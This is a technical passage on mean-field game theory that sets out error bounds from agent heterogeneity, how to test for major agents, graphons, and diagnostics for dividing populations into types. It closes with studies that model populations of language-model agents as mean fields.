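- β is the largest difference between any agent's reward and the average one. It lies between 0 and 1 because rewards do.

If every agent follows an equilibrium policy of the averaged game, no agent can gain more than O(1/√N + α + β) by deviating.

In the online mirror descent example with cars and lorries, the long road takes a car one hour and a lorry 0.6 hours. If half the vehicles are of each type, the long road takes 0.8 hours in the averaged game, so β is 0.2. At that game's equilibrium, every driver takes the short road with probability 0.8, which makes both roads equally slow. A car driver could then save 2.4 minutes by always taking the short road, and a lorry driver could save 9.6 minutes by always taking the long one. Adding more vehicles doesn't reduce these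 gains. With a separate mean field for each type, α and β are zero within each type and the gains disappear, apart from the usual random error.

Over H steps, the part of the bound with β grows in proportion to H. The part with α grows like H³ if the crowd neither amplifies nor dampens small differences, and exponentially if it amplifies them. In a ten-step game where total rewards can reach 10, β = 0.1 therefore adds about 1 to the bound. Even in the H³ case, α = 0.1 adds about 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. In Yardim and He's epidemic game, α and β were both about 0.1 over 20 steps, so the bound was too loose there as well, but the shared policy still reached low exploitability.

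Because α and β are maxima, one unusual agent can make them large. A single lorry among 999 cars gives β ≈ 0.4 although it barely affects the cars, so it makes sense to check how many agents differ as well as how much. A natural rule, though no theorem establishes it, is to keep splitting a type until the remaining differences within it are smaller than the random error of its average.

### Testing whether an agent is major

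Whether an agent is major depends on how its influence shrinks as the population grows.

Yardim and He give a condition that can be used to rule out dominant players. Let N be the number of agents, and let C be the largest change that one agent can cause in another agent's reward or transition probabilities by changing its own state and action. The averaged game then has a Lipschitz constant of at most N × C times a factor that depends on how many state-action pairs affect an agent. The condition is that N × C stays bounded as N grows.

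A driver who switches roads changes the share on road A by C = 1/N, so N × C is 1 for any number of drivers. The operator in the bridge example changes the expected share by 0.6, so N × C is 60 with 100 drivers and 6,000 with 10,000. The operator is a major agent because N × C grows with the number of drivers.

The test can also flag every agent at once. If everyone gets a bonus of 1 when more than half the agents stand in one cell, as in the first section, C is 1 for all of them. But one agent's move changes the bonus only when the others are almost exactly evenly split. If the others choose by flipping coins, the probability of such a split is about 0.8/√N, or 8% for 100 agents and 0.8% for 10,000. Treating everyone as major would be pointless here, since the sudden jump in the reward causes the problem.

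A real population is finite, so the modeller has to decide what would grow with N. A fund's influence halves if its holdings stay the same while the market doubles, but doesn't change if it keeps 5% of the market. For a population of fixed size, a simpler approach is to compare the agent's influence with the random variation. Suppose an agent can change the share of drivers on one of two routes by 5 percentage points. If 100 drivers choose between the routes at random, the share already has a standard deviation of 5 points, so modelling the agent separately might not help much. With 10,000 drivers, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, and the agent's effect stands out.

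### A continuum of types

Types have sharp boundaries, but agents can differ gradually. Graphons describe such cases by assigning an interaction strength to every pair of agents. Laurière labels the agents from 0 to 1 and writes W(u, v) for the interaction strength between agents u and v.

W describes ordinary types if it is constant on blocks, but if it varies smoothly, cutting the labels into K blocks causes an error. For W(u, v) = 1 − |u − v|, the weights are wrong by at most 1/K, as in the assumed formula for the lumping error, so sixteen types would get every weight right to within about 0.06.

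The weights needn't add up to 1. In this example, they add up to 0.75 for an agent in the middle and 0.5 for one at either end. The modeller should keep this difference if the mean field represents the amount of traffic around a driver, because the difference is real. If the mean field represents the neighbours' average behaviour, the modeller has to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

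Graphons work for dense networks, in which each agent interacts with a share of the population that doesn't shrink to zero as N grows. They don't fit traffic in which each car reacts only to the ten nearest cars, because ten cars become a negligible share as N grows. Laurière notes that researchers have proposed extensions for sparser networks.

To compute a solution, one can divide the labels into intervals, which again requires choosing K, or train a neural network that takes the label as an input. *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (2025) uses a more general model, in which agents respond to the full collection of distributions, one per label, instead of a weighted mixture.

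### Weighting neighbours instead of grouping them

Instead of using fixed groups, a model can give each agent its own weighted average of the others. Laurière's finite model assigns a fixed weight to every pair of agents. Even if the weights are symmetric, 1,000 agents require about half a million of them, whereas 16 types require only 136. The attention and causal weights described earlier are learned and can change with the situation. This is useful if, say, a lorry matters to the cars behind it on a hill but hardly affects them on a motorway.

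Unequal weights make an average less reliable. Suppose an agent has 100 neighbours, gives three of them 30% of the weight each, and splits the remaining 10% among the other 97. The weighted average then fluctuates as much as a plain average over fewer than four agents. A model that replaces it with its expected value is about as inaccurate as one that treats a type with four members as infinitely large. An agent that observes the weighted average directly avoids this error.

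### Signs of a wrong division

Simulations can show whether a model has too few types. If the gap between the model's predictions and a simulation halves when the population is four times as large, it is probably random error. If the gap hardly changes, the model has probably left out a type, a major agent or common noise.

When the population's size is fixed, random variation in its behavior gives further clues about how to divide it. If 1,000 identical drivers independently choose road A with probability 0.5, the variance of the share on A is 0.00025. The table compares this variance with those in the earlier examples, where the average share is also 0.5.

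| Population of 1,000 | Variance relative to identical, independent drivers |
|---|---|
| Half choose A with probability 0.9, half with 0.1 | 0.36 |
| A bridge operator moves everyone's probability between 0.8 and 0.2 | 361 |

Unusually small variation suggests that the model groups together agents who behave differently, and unusually large variation suggests that something influences many agents at once. A population with both problems can look normal, so a value near 1 is only weak evidence that neither is present.

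Exploitability can be misleading if it is computed in the simplified model. In the averaged game of cars and lorries, it is zero at the equilibrium, although a lorry driver could save almost ten minutes by deviating in the original game. The best check is therefore to simulate the original game and let one agent of each real kind deviate.

A population may have too many types if two types learn nearly the same policy, or if a clustering algorithm keeps moving agents back and forth between groups. If merging two types doesn't raise exploitability in the original game, the split wasn't worth the extra data. Repeating the training several times also helps, because differences between runs can be larger than the effect of adding one type.

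### Populations of language models

Some recent mean-field models use language models as agents, and a text description of a person can serve as the agent's state. The time needed to simulate every individual is a strong reason to simplify. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that an epidemic simulation with 1,000 such agents can take more than 90 hours on an ordinary computer, and it replaces many individual agents with representative ones.

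A representative has to be able to randomise. In the road example, a fifth of the lorries take the short road at equilibrium. A language model that picks one road for all the lorries cannot produce this outcome, so it has to give the probability of taking each road instead. The same paper notes that prompted language models have trouble reaching stable outcomes in games that require randomisation.

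*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates how people react to news on the Chinese social network Weibo. One language model writes a short summary of what the population has said so far, which serves as the mean field. A second writes each user's next post from this summary and the user's profile. All users share one policy and differ only in their profiles, so each user's type is part of the state, written as text.

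The data cover about 4,500 real events, and each simulation starts with real posts before the model begins generating them. Mi and colleagues report that adding the summary cut the KL divergence between the simulated and real distributions of posts by 47%. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method also did better than showing agents the most popular posts, which is a crude way of giving influential users individual weight.

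A written summary isn't a true average, however, because the model that writes it can devote half the text to a single influential account instead of giving each user a weight of 1/N. Unequal weighting may be an advantage on a social network, but the usual error bounds don't cover it.

*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) points out that simulators of this kind receive the list of active participants at every step, so comparing their output with real data tests their predictions of what people write but not of who takes part. A model with types would likewise take the size of each type at each step from the data. To predict a public reaction in advance, it would also have to predict how many people of each type join in.

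Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its recent encounters. To simulate large populations with little computation, the researchers recorded how likely a language model was to choose each word for every possible memory. Their mean-field equation tracks the share of agents with each memory.

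In small groups, the word everyone adopted often depended on chance. Above a critical size, populations that reached agreement always settled on the same word, as the mean-field equation predicts. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the pair of words, so there is no general population size above which a mean-field description of language-model agents is reliable.

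The experiment also shows a risk of sorting agents by their individual behavior. Four language models had nearly identical individual preferences between the words "her" and "his", yet populations of two of them settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". Clustering the models only by their first choices would have put all four in one type.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a mean-field formula on 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8. The agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position gave a control bonus, and a competing reward peaked 12 steps away. The formula predicted that the population's average position would respond smoothly to the two incentives if the agents stayed spread out.

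The agents didn't stay spread out in any of the 72 runs. If the bonus was larger than the peak reward, they all moved to the bonus. If it was much smaller, they gathered at or near the peak. In between, chance could decide the outcome. With one setting, seven of eight runs ended near the peak and one near the bonus.

Qian concludes that no language-model population tested so far fits the smooth behaviour that such mean-field models assume, but this applies only to this kind of formula, not to mean-field models in general. The agents also earned a reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours, and a preference for crowds can produce several equilibria in a mean-field game too. The equation of Flint and colleagues has two possible end points for the same reason. Dividing Qian's population into types wouldn't have helped, because all the agents were copies of one model. Neither experiment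 mixed different language models in one population. For such a mixture, the obvious first division to try would be a separate mean field for each model.
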